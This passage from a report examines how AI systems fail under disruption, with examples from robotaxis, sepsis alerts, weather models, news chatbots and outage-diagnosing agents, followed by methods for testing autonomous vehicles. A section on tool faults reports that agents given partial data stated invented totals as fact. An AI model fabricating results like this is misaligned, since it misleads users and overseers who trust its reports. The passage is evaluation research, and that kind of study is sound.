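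The exchange is probably a good one for isolated crashes. That is much less certain for blackouts and other citywide events, where the exchange could get worse as fleets grow. If a company doubles the number of cars in a city without changing their software, the next blackout will affect about twice as many of them, and the streets will have no more room for traffic to get around them.

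## Evidence from hospitals, weather forecasts, chatbots and software agents

Nobody outside the robotaxi companies can calculate a failure ratio for their cars, because public records omit the disrupted scenes where nothing went wrong. Other fields have better data. Hospitals log every alert, weather services store each forecast with the weather that followed, and researchers can give a software agent the same task with and without a broken tool. If AI systems in these fields also fail more often under disruption, the problem is less likely to be specific to driving.

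### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to score each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The model alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused these alerts because nurses reported that there were too many.

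*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same increase in four health systems. The study applied one alert threshold at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that week, an average of 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert each day. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) did.

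A doubled alert rate does not prove that the model became less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which kept fairly healthy people away. If none of these missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. Their absence therefore explains at most 5 points of the 11-point rise in the alert rate. It can't explain why the number of alerts also rose, by 410 a day, or 43%.

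The two effects appeared at different times in the weekly figures. In the first full week after the first case, the number of patients fell by 13% and the number of alerts barely changed. Between the second and fifth weeks, the number of patients fell by 5% but alerts rose by 44%. That rise must have come from sicker patients, false alerts or both.

Many patients really were sicker. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) examined admissions to five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Of the patients who tested positive for the coronavirus, 28.2% had sepsis that the researchers linked to the virus. In the first months of the pandemic, a third of patients with this kind of sepsis died.

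More sepsis can raise the number of alerts while making each alert more trustworthy. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a model flagged 62% of hospitalizations with sepsis and 12.4% of those without it. Only 3.3% of hospitalizations involved sepsis, so there were six false alerts for every true one. If p is the share of patients with sepsis, then

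share of patients flagged = 0.62p + 0.124(1 − p)

Raising p from 3.3% to 28.2% increases the share of patients flagged from 14% to 26%, but at the higher value only about one alert in three is false. A ward full of coronavirus patients could therefore get almost twice as many alerts, most of them correct.

This calculation assumes that the model detects sepsis as well in coronavirus patients as in others, which is uncertain because the infection was new. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study doesn't show how many of the 410 additional alerts were false. Even a correct alert could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis response for bacterial infections. Alerts also took up nurses' time when they had little to spare, much as the San Francisco blackout sent more requests to remote assistants who were already busy.

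Pausing the alerts may also have harmed patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that such systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. This association does not prove that the alerts prevented deaths, and Wong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet shown a reliable benefit to patients.

A simple monitor could have detected the change before Michigan's pause. In the eight weeks before the first case, the average alert rate stayed at 9% or 10%. It reached 11% one week after the first case and 15% a week later. A single hospital's figures would fluctuate more than this average, and the alert rate alone can't show whether a rise comes from sicker patients or false alerts. To find out, staff would have to compare a sample of alerts with the patients' eventual diagnoses. Retraining the model would take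 longer, because in the first weeks of a new disease a hospital has few confirmed cases to train it on.

### Record heat and unprecedented storms

Researchers can compare AI weather models with physics-based ones, a kind of comparison the sepsis study lacked. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, while AI models learn from decades of past weather. If both kinds do worse on an extreme event, the event is probably hard to forecast, but if only the AI models do worse, the cause is more likely to be the AI.

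In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared several AI models with HRES, a physics model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They selected weather in 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for its location and calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, although one heatwave can break records at many neighboring points on the map.

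Most of the AI models forecast temperature more accurately than HRES across all weather, but HRES beat every AI model on record-breaking weather at almost all forecast ranges. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each model's forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in its training data.

That pattern suggests the AI models struggle with unfamiliar inputs, but the way the researchers chose events may have helped HRES. They looked only at cases where a record was broken, so they did not penalize a model for forecasting records that never came. Zhang and colleagues also checked cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found that the ranking depends on how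 heavily a score penalizes false alarms. Its figures imply the following results for every 1,000 heat records that occurred in 2022.

| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora (AI) | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 184 | 816 | 182 |

HRES forecast 263 more records than Aurora but raised 878 more false alarms, or about 3.3 for each additional record. HRES is therefore the better choice for a city where a missed heatwave does 20 times as much harm as a false warning, but Aurora is better if it does only twice as much. Biegert and colleagues conclude that the models contain roughly the same information about coming extremes and differ mainly in how readily they forecast one.

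The AI models tend not to forecast records, partly because developers often train such models to minimize the average squared error. This makes them forecast the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow there is a 30% chance of 41°C and a 70% chance of 36°C. The model forecasts the mean, 37.5°C, so it does not forecast a new record even if it has learned the odds perfectly.

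Newer AI models avoid this problem by producing many possible outcomes instead of one. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them with the European Centre's physics ensemble, a set of 50 simulations. In forecasts of record heat in 2022 made three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the physics ensemble on a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every simulation in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

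The size of that advantage depends on the data used to check the forecasts. The two AI models completely missed 50% to 52% of records when checked against weather station readings, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. Results were mixed when the forecasts were checked against an older reconstruction of past weather. A simple statistical correction cut the physics ensemble's complete misses to between 9% and 16%, although the AI models still gave better probabilities. The study covers only temperature and only one year, but it is good evidence that AI forecasts are not always worse when a record is broken.

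These records are also only mildly novel. Records for a single place, month and hour are fairly common, and the 2022 data contain more than two per land point on average. A temperature that is new for London may be ordinary for Madrid, so the training data of a global weather model may include many similar days from elsewhere.

A storm stronger than any in the training data is a harder test for an AI weather model. Climate scientists call an extreme a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but missing from the historical record (*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*). In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by deleting storms from a model's training data. They trained five versions of the AI model FourCastNet, including one without any samples from 1979 to 2015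 that contained a tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above. They then tested that version on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class.

The model could not forecast storms stronger than those it had trained on, according to a summary on envfluids, the research group's website. But when the training data included strong storms in one region, the model showed promise in forecasting them in another. This is direct evidence that missing precedents cause failures, because the researchers changed only the training data. It comes from one older model, though. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, which also suggests that a precedent elsewhere in the world can be enough.

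AI models forecast severe but familiar hurricanes very well. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) evaluates WeatherNext Cyclones, which Google DeepMind trained partly on a database of nearly 5,000 past storms. For storms from 2023 to 2025, the model's five-day position forecasts were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for the European physics ensemble. Its three-day wind-speed forecasts were also 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialized physics model.

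WeatherNext Cyclones even improved forecasts of rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. The researchers divided the number of correct forecasts by the total number of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. On this measure it scored 0.5, compared with just under 0.3 for the leading operational models.

The storm database may explain some of that success. WeatherNext 2, which did not have the same specialized training, gave better probabilities for a storm's position than the physics ensemble in about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that it tended to underestimate the storms' peak winds. Ordinary weather data blur the strongest winds, so even a model trained on many severe storms can fail on them because the data describe them badly.

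A storm can also be unusual without being especially strong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather forecast tropical cyclone tracks better overall than physics-based models but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Pangu-Weather is an early AI model, so newer ones may do better.

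Forecasters can combine different kinds of model. The US National Hurricane Center already averages the forecasts of several models. When Alet and colleagues combined those averages with WeatherNext Cyclones in a simulation, using weights tuned on storms from 2022, position errors fell by 28% on average and wind-speed errors by 6%. The gain came partly from the low correlation between WeatherNext Cyclones' errors and those of the physics models. Littlewood and Miller's theory predicts this benefit when two systems use different methods.

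### Chatbots and breaking news

A chatbot's training data don't include today's news, so it has to rely on a web search. In the first hours after an attack or accident, that search may find many copies of a false claim and few reliable reports. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. In June 2025, 11 chatbots failed 40% of its tests, and NewsGuard (2025) blamed some of the errors on scarce or delayed reporting. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of their answers (NewsGuard, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026).

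The difference between those rates may come from the choice of claims rather than from better chatbots. The January audit used ten claims, so one claim that every chatbot got wrong would add ten percentage points. Euronews (2025) reports that NewsGuard asks about each claim in three ways: neutrally, in a way that assumes the claim is true, and in a way that tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards. With 11 chatbots, this gives 330 answers, but they cover only ten independent claims.

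The audits also have a flaw like the one in the weather studies. Every claim they test is false, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score. In an emergency, that chatbot would also deny true reports, such as a genuine evacuation order.

There is no good baseline for ordinary news either. A study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union found significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers to questions about news, 37% of Copilot's, 36% of ChatGPT's and 30% of Perplexity's (Tech Brew, 2025). These figures can't be meaningfully compared with NewsGuard's 28% for contested claims, because the broadcasters also counted problems such as wrong attributions, which accounted for most of Gemini's failures.

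A better test is to ask chatbots about the same claim before and after reliable reporting appears. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, has come close to this since February 2026 by questioning chatbots just before it publishes its articles. In five months it found 39 major errors, some about images that supposedly showed the war in Iran. Some chatbots answered correctly days later, often citing Full Fact's article, which suggests that they had lacked a good source. Others kept giving the wrong answer. Full Fact's summary doesn't give the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown.

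Most of the chatbots Full Fact asked also wrongly described an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real. Someone who checked the picture with two or three of them could easily have taken their agreement as confirmation.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six commercial chatbots, which found that accuracy varied widely between regions and that the chatbots performed much worse when questions were imperfect. People caught up in a breaking event are especially likely to ask such questions, because they may have heard a wrong name or number.

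Chatbots can decline to answer as a fallback, but companies have largely abandoned this option. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that most chatbots declined questions about news and politics in 2024, but answered all of NewsGuard's prompts by 2025. Over that year, the share of Gemini's answers containing false claims rose from 7% to 17%, while Claude's did not change. Companies also added web search in this period, so fewer refusals may not be the only cause of the rise.

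Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about a breaking event and gets 30 wrong. If it could recognize weak evidence well enough to decline 50 of the questions, including 20 it would have gotten wrong, it would give 10 wrong answers instead of 30, but it would also withhold 30 correct answers. NewsGuard's fail rate counts refusals as failures, so the cautious chatbot would score worse, at 60% instead of 30%.

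People also believe false early reports, and none of these audits put the same questions to people with access to the same web pages, so they don't show how much of the problem is due to AI. The audits show that the problem persisted into 2026, but they predate the newest chatbots.

### Software agents that diagnose outages

Software agents can work on a disruption directly. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as file readers and databases. When an online service fails, engineers may have to search hundreds of connected programs for the cause, and the program that reports the most errors is often not the one that failed first.

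The newest scores come from *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 90 outages from eight public collections, including the OpenRCA and ITBench benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra named the right component first in 86.7% of cases, compared with 38.9% for the best statistical method and 5.5% for random guessing. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much cheaper model, reached 85.6% at about five cents per case.

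Agents that had to follow procedures written in advance did much worse. Across three less powerful models, five such agents averaged between 16% and 53%, while three methods that left the model free to investigate or reason averaged between 65% and 77%. In one case, an online shop's inventory service became unreachable. It logged no errors because requests had stopped arriving, while the shopping-cart service that depended on it logged many. Two agents with fixed procedures wrongly identified the cart service as the cause. One agent's procedure did not include checking the logs, and the other agent examined only calls that a service had received.

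That case is one example, and Bi and colleagues did not test whether removing the procedures would improve those agents. But it resembles Waymo's fixed rule for dark traffic signals, which had worked in smaller outages but failed in a larger one.

These scores apply to fairly simple outages. The agents' own tools were working, and the researchers excluded cases with several faults, incomplete data or problems before the outage began. They screened 542 cases, and 348 passed. Excluding the other cases makes the scores easier to interpret, but missing data and overlapping faults are common during a large outage.

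A correct diagnosis may also rest on weak evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) found that GPT-5, an older model, named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one test system and 29.4% on another. An engineer who sees only the answer can't tell a confirmed diagnosis from a guess, and acting on a wrong guess could interrupt a service that still works.

### When an agent's own tools fail

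Experiments that break an agent's tools come closest to measuring a failure ratio, because researchers can keep the task the same. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) reports that performance fell noticeably when 10% of tool calls failed and fell further at 30%. At a 10% failure rate, a task with 20 tool calls has an 88% chance of at least one failed call, if failures are independent.

Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, compared agents' performance with and without faults, most of them permanent. The average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 when faults were present. If points lost stand in for failures, the agents failed 3.5 times as much with faults (6.77 points lost) as without them (1.92). The larger of the two language models had six times as many parameters as the smaller but kept no greater share of its fault-free score. Both models came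 from the same family, so the result doesn't show that newer designs would do equally badly.

The size of the drop depends on which faults researchers choose. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites another benchmark, AgentChaos, in which faults in the connection to the language model reduced success rates by up to 50 percentage points.

How an agent fails matters as much as how often it fails. If an agent reports that a database is unavailable, its user can look elsewhere, but if it invents a figure, it may cause another failure later. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, introduced nine kinds of fault while four agents worked on 30 tasks, all of which could still be solved another way. Over 2,100 runs, the agents succeeded 19% to 68% of the time, and 6% to 26% of runs ended with the agent stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

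The most dangerous faults produced no error message. When a file was locked, agents usually reported failure and gave a false answer in only 15% of runs. When a tool returned only part of the data with no warning, they gave a false answer in 38%. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

The researchers confirmed the effect by changing only what the faulty tool returned. The agent gave false answers in 35% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, compared with 16% when it returned a message that the data were unavailable. In 91% of runs with partial or corrupted data, the agent repeated the faulty request at most once, so it probably accepted the data as correct. The Cruise robotaxi made a similar mistake when its sensors detected only a woman's raised leg and its software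 treated the leg's position as hers.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a stronger AI model to monitor the agent, and automatic checks of its answers against the data it had received. These additions reduced false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when data were partly missing. The monitor started only after an error appeared, and the checks could not catch an answer based on half a table because it matched the half that the agent had received. Telling the agent never to invent a value did not help with partial data, because the agent had not detected that anything was missing.

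More capable agents seem to recover better, but they don't always give fewer false answers. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar success rates, but DeepSeek-V4 gave false answers in 5.5% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19%. Even DeepSeek-V4 gave false answers in 27% of the runs with partial data. When the researchers let DeepSeek-V4 change the permissions on locked files, its success rate on those tasks rose from 10% to 82%. In a real outage, however, the lock might be there to protect the file.

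Stronger models are now available, and they may check their data more carefully. Kaynar and colleagues give no scores for runs without faults, so their results don't provide a failure ratio. No people attempted the tasks either. A tired analyst could also easily add up only half a table, but might notice that a month of sales was missing.

### Which causes the cases support

The sepsis alerts mainly support the idea that disruption makes conditions harder for everyone. The patients were sicker and the staff had less time, which would have strained any warning system. The model may also have misjudged a disease that was missing from its training data, but the alert counts can't show whether it did.

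Weather forecasting gives the best evidence that unfamiliar inputs cause failures, because Sun and colleagues produced the failure by deleting storms from the training data. The effect seems to depend on whether similar weather appears anywhere in that data, since AI models forecast many severe hurricanes and local heat records very well.

Evidence from both chatbots and software agents supports the idea that systems fail when they lose something they rely on. The evidence from agents is much stronger because researchers broke the agents' tools and left the tasks unchanged. The lack of reliable early reports is a plausible explanation for the chatbots' failures, but it also makes the truth harder for people to find.

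The evidence that shared design makes AI systems fail together is indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that AI weather models tended to make errors on the same record-breaking events, and most of the chatbots that Full Fact asked misjudged the same picture. Shared training data could explain both findings, but the events and the picture may also have been hard for any model. The 24 hospitals all used the same sepsis model, yet the change in alert rates varied widely among the smaller ones, probably because their patients differed.

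## Tests that reproduce disrupted conditions

Testers of automated vehicles can create a disruption instead of waiting for one, much as researchers broke the tools of software agents.

### Why ordinary miles are a poor test

Suppose a car fails in a share p of its encounters with some kind of disrupted scene. The chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, of about

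p = 3/n

To show that a car fails at fewer than 0.1% of dark junctions, a company must test it at 3,000 of them without a failure. If the car meets one every 10,000 miles, that takes 30 million miles. If it fails once, the test takes about 47 million miles.

Waymo's fleet drives 30 million miles in less than eight weeks, so gathering evidence by driving may be practical for the largest company. A company with 100 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would need more than eight years. Even Waymo gets this evidence only after its cars are driving among the public, and a software update can make the old miles irrelevant. The encounters also have to be independent. The 829 Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout encountered thousands of dark signals, but all in the same blackout, so even if no car had failed that night, it would have been weak evidence about the next blackout.

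A limit of 0.1% is also fairly loose. If a car fails at 1 in 10,000 ordinary junctions, this limit shows only that the failure ratio is below 10. Showing that it is below 2 would take 15,000 encounters without a failure, or 150 million miles of driving.

Testers should report results for disrupted scenes separately, because a single pass rate hides how much less certain the results are for those scenes. If a car passes all 10,000 of its tests, its overall failure rate is probably below 0.03%. But if 100 of those tests used disrupted scenes, the results show only that its failure rate in such scenes is probably below 3%.

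In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn against concentrating on rare situations. They cite a study in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. That is a good reason to keep testing ordinary driving, but the crash rate could still be much higher when such conditions or behavior are present. If the other 10% of crashes happened in situations that make up 1% of driving, the crash rate there would be 11 times the rate elsewhere.

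### Lists of scenes

The simplest alternative to testing by mileage is a scenario catalogue. Testers use crash records, traffic rules and experience to list situations that a car should handle, then record whether it passes or fails each one. *OVPD* (2026), a dataset from an automated-driving contest, includes an ambulance that runs a red light while hidden from view, a broken-down vehicle that appears when the car ahead changes lanes, and road works missing from the map.

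Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, show how to turn one entry into a test. When another car cuts in, the difficulty depends mainly on the gap between the two cars and their difference in speed. The researchers took realistic values from 11,701 recorded cut-ins and graded each combination by how hard the automated car would have to brake. They then chose 36 cases, with more from the difficult end, and ran each three times, counting a collision in any run as a failure.

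Researchers tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on 14 maneuvers in simulation, and it passed six. It hit a person crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs. It never hit a stopped vehicle that partly blocked its lane, but it left too much room around the vehicle in 67% of cases, which could matter at a crash scene where space is limited.

None of the 14 maneuvers in the catalogue involves an officer, smoke or a dark traffic signal, and the tests covered only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather.

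*SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates seven situations involving emergency vehicles, such as an ambulance passing between two queues or crossing a junction against a red light. The researchers scored four object detectors from 0 to 1, with missed vehicles and false detections both lowering the score. The detectors averaged about 0.42 where traffic was clearing a path and 0.62 where the emergency vehicle ran a red light. When cars pull aside, they crowd together at odd angles, which probably makes them harder to detect.

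The learned models also predicted vehicle movements poorly. On average, the best one misplaced vehicles by 1.88 meters over the next five seconds, while assuming that every vehicle would keep its current speed and direction gave an error of 1.44 meters. Zhu and colleagues also asked five general-purpose AI models to label 105 videos as normal, a near miss or a collision. The model with the highest accuracy, 70%, labeled every video as normal, so it failed to identify any of the 31 near misses and collisions.

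These results do not isolate the effect of the emergency. The detection and prediction tests used only one recording of each situation, and the models had no training on the simulator's images. The sensors were also on the emergency vehicle, not on a car that had to make way for it. The simulator can replay the same streets and traffic without an emergency, but the first release contains no such recordings. Adding them would allow researchers to measure the failure rate without an emergency, which they need to calculate the failure ratio.

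### Combinations of disruptions

Disruptions often occur together, and tests that cover them one at a time can miss failures that only a combination causes. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten disruptions that are each present or absent give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations.

Six well-chosen tests are enough to cover every pair of settings:

| Test | Disruptions present |
|---|---|
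| 1 | None |
| 2 | Dark signal, lost network, smoke, officer directing traffic, wreckage in the lane, flashing lights |
| 3 | Dark signal, lost network, smoke, night, heavy rain, road closure missing from the map |
| 4 | Dark signal, officer directing traffic, wreckage in the lane, night, heavy rain, crowd in the road |
| 5 | Lost network, officer directing traffic, flashing lights, night, road closure missing from the map, crowd in the road |
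| 6 | Smoke, wreckage in the lane, flashing lights, heavy rain, road closure missing from the map, crowd in the road |

For any two disruptions, the tests cover all four combinations of present and absent. For example, test 4 has both a dark signal and a crowd, tests 2 and 3 have the dark signal without the crowd, tests 5 and 6 have the crowd without the dark signal, and test 1 has neither.

These tests leave out 30 of the 120 possible combinations of three disruptions. One of the 30 is a dark traffic signal, a lost network connection and a crowd, which is close to what some cars may have faced in the San Francisco blackout.

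The value of testing disrupted conditions together depends on how many of them it takes to cause a failure. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that one or two factors caused most of the software failures it examined, and that in several studies, testing every combination of four to six factors found all the faults that exhaustive testing found. That evidence comes from conventional software, such as the software in web browsers and medical devices. A learned model may also fail because an image changes slightly in a way that no list of factors describes.

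Covering larger groups also takes many more tests. For 20 factors with five settings each, one common method needs 444 tests to cover every group of three and 3,019 to cover every group of four. That many tests are feasible in a simulator but not on a test track.

Combining six disruptions in one test also makes the results harder to interpret. If smoke stops the car at the start of test 2, the tester learns nothing about how it responds to the officer. After a failure, the tester has to remove disruptions one at a time to find the cause. Six passes are too few to estimate the failure rate, because a car that fails 39% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing six tests in a row.

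Yes-or-no settings also leave out how severe a disruption is and the order in which events happen. For example, a junction where an officer takes over before the signal fails is different from one where the signal has been dark for ten minutes when the officer arrives.

### Breaking parts on purpose

Fault injection reproduces disruptions to the system itself by deliberately breaking a component or input during a test. The tester chooses the fault, its start time and its severity, then compares runs with and without it. Many faults are "too rare, timing-dependent, or unsafe" to wait for in normal use, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents.

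For years, software companies have deliberately caused failures in live services to check that the services can handle them. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces this practice, known as chaos engineering, to a set of Netflix tools called the Simian Army. The idea has been slower to spread to tests of AI agents. Iannillo and Owotogbe point out that the usual benchmarks assume that tools respond correctly and on time.

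In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on the kind of small computer that a car might carry, while a simulator supplied the camera images and carried out the driving commands. This setup can reveal delays inside the computer that a simulation alone may miss. Yuan and Kurdahi made the software lose some camera frames.

When the share of lost frames rose from 1% to 10%, the success rate fell from 97% to 55% for overtaking, but only from 99.6% to 94% for following another vehicle. A tester who tried only following, the easier maneuver, might have concluded that losing 10% of frames was tolerable. However, the failure rates rose by similar factors, about 16 for overtaking and 14 for following. The second factor is imprecise because the 0.4% failure rate at 1% frame loss could come from a single failure in 240 runs.

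Preparing such tests by hand is slow, so Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to write them, which they estimate cuts preparation time by a factor of 72. The generated tests reproduced the trend but understated the damage. With 10% of frames lost, overtaking succeeded 62% of the time in the generated tests, compared with 55% in the tests prepared by hand.

Testers can also corrupt the output of the perception software. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 9,661 simulations with false perceptions and 8,695 without, all at a junction with no traffic signal. Missed objects, phantom objects, blind regions, delays and errors in angle each raised the odds of a collision. Drift in the estimated position of other vehicles reduced the distance to the nearest one but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision.

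This method suits errors like the one in the Cruise crash, where the software got the pedestrian's location wrong. It can show what such an error would lead to, but not how often real perception software makes it.

A test that adds a fault to an otherwise normal junction reproduces only part of a disrupted scene. A better experiment runs each test in four versions: an ordinary scene, the same scene with a fault, a disrupted scene, and a disrupted scene with the fault. Suppose a self-driving car fails in 1, 5, 10 and 200 of every 10,000 runs, respectively. If the effects of the fault and the disruption simply added together, the car would fail in 14 runs of the fourth version. The other 186 failures come from the combination, and testing the fault and the disruption separately would not have revealed them.

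Testers can also make the human backup unavailable. For example, they could simulate 800 cars in a blackout and withhold all responses from remote assistance for ten minutes. That test would probably have exposed the danger in Waymo's rule for dark traffic signals.

### Searching for failures

In an adaptive search, a program chooses the disruptions, whereas the methods so far require a person to choose them. The program tries a disruption in a simulator, scores how close the car came to failing, and uses the score to pick the next disruption.

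In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied two such programs to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test, a car cut in front of the truck while random errors shifted the truck's estimate of the car's position. In 2,000 runs with randomly chosen errors, the truck never hit the car. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate under those conditions was probably below 0.15%.

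A search program called adaptive stress testing, which was trained to cause collisions, did so in 94.6% of 300 runs. This is not the truck's failure rate, because the program often used combinations of errors that were very unlikely to occur by chance. Most of the collisions also followed a similar pattern.

The other program repeatedly kept the most dangerous 30% of the error patterns it had tried and learned to generate more like them. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but the errors it used were more varied and more likely to occur. The truck's brakes could not have prevented four of these collisions, but better planning might have prevented the other five. Both methods are cheap, at about 52 cents of computing per collision for this program and 2 cents for adaptive stress testing.

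The study covered only one maneuver, and Warner and colleagues did not check whether the same errors would make a real truck crash. Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company whose engineers took part, helped fund the work.

A search finds only the kind of failure that its score rewards. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (Cho and Behl, 2020) describes an early example, in which a search program learned to set a dense fog that disabled the car's perception and stopped it mid-drive. A program that scored only collisions would count that stop as a success for the car. To find harmful stops, the score must also include how long the car blocks the road.

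Searches also become harder as scenes become more crowded. According to *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), existing methods often work poorly with many interacting vehicles and rely on a few hand-picked variables. A crash scene with firefighters, officers and impatient drivers involves far more interactions than a single car cutting in.

### From staged failures back to a rate

Creating difficult scenes on purpose makes failures more common than they would be on the road. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test a weight. Let p(x) be how often situation x occurs in reality and q(x) how often it occurs in the test. With n tests, the estimated failure rate is

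P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × f(xᵢ)

where f is 1 if the system fails in test i and 0 if it does not. A situation that is five times as common in the test as in reality gets a weight of one-fifth.

Suppose an officer overrides the signal at 10% of real disrupted scenes, but a tester includes an officer in 500 of 1,000 simulated ones. The car fails in 50 of the scenes with an officer and 5 of those without one, a raw failure rate of 5.5%. To correct for the extra officers, the tester weights each type of scene by its real share divided by its simulated share, which is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, with an officer and 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, without one. The corrected estimate is (50 × 0.2 + 5 × 1.8)/1,000, or 1.9%.

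The advantage of importance sampling over random sampling grows as failures become rarer. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), a tester using random sampling needs roughly 100,000 runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to within about 10%, because that precision requires about 100 failures. Importance sampling can collect those failures in far fewer runs.

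In a well-known 2023 demonstration at the University of Michigan, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and their colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at critical moments, then had real automated vehicles respond to them on a test track. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that this reduced the test miles required by 99.99%, which would turn 30 million miles into 3,000. But the reduction came from making other drivers more dangerous, and nobody knows whether simulating confused crowds and traffic signals without power would allow a similar one.

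In the 2026 follow-up, Liu, Wang and colleagues ran Autoware through about 3,500 simulated laps of the Michigan test site. In the weighted results, Autoware crashed once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in the area. Autoware is far less polished than a commercial robotaxi's software, so the figure should not be applied to Waymo.

During the laps, Autoware also made two harmful stops that nobody had planned to test. In one, another car edged into a roundabout, and Autoware changed its path and got stuck. The developers later fixed this fault. In the other, Autoware stopped at a green light and blocked the traffic behind it. It had predicted that a crossing car would drive through, because its predictions did not account for that car's red light.

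Neither stop counts toward the crash rate, and the researchers did not study effects on congestion. They also gave Autoware the true positions of nearby objects, so the laps did not test its perception. The method could work for disrupted scenes, but this study does not show how well.

Importance sampling also depends on knowing how common each situation is. If officers override the signal at 20% of disrupted scenes instead of 10%, the estimate in the example rises from 1.9% to 2.8%, even though the car behaves the same way. Testers should publish the failure rate for each kind of scene so that others can apply better weights later.

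A more serious error arises when the test misses one kind of failure entirely, because unsampled failures add nothing to the estimate. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a mathematical test problem with three separate regions of failure. One adaptive method missed the third, and its estimate was clearly biased.

Testers should also stop the weighting at the failure rate for disrupted scenes, because averaging it into ordinary driving would hide it.

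### Replayed and generated scenes

Real incidents make good tests because they include details a designer might not think of. Testers rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the current software drive through it. Language models can speed up the rebuilding. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026), automatic checks of rebuilt scenes usually found as many traffic violations as human assessors expected.

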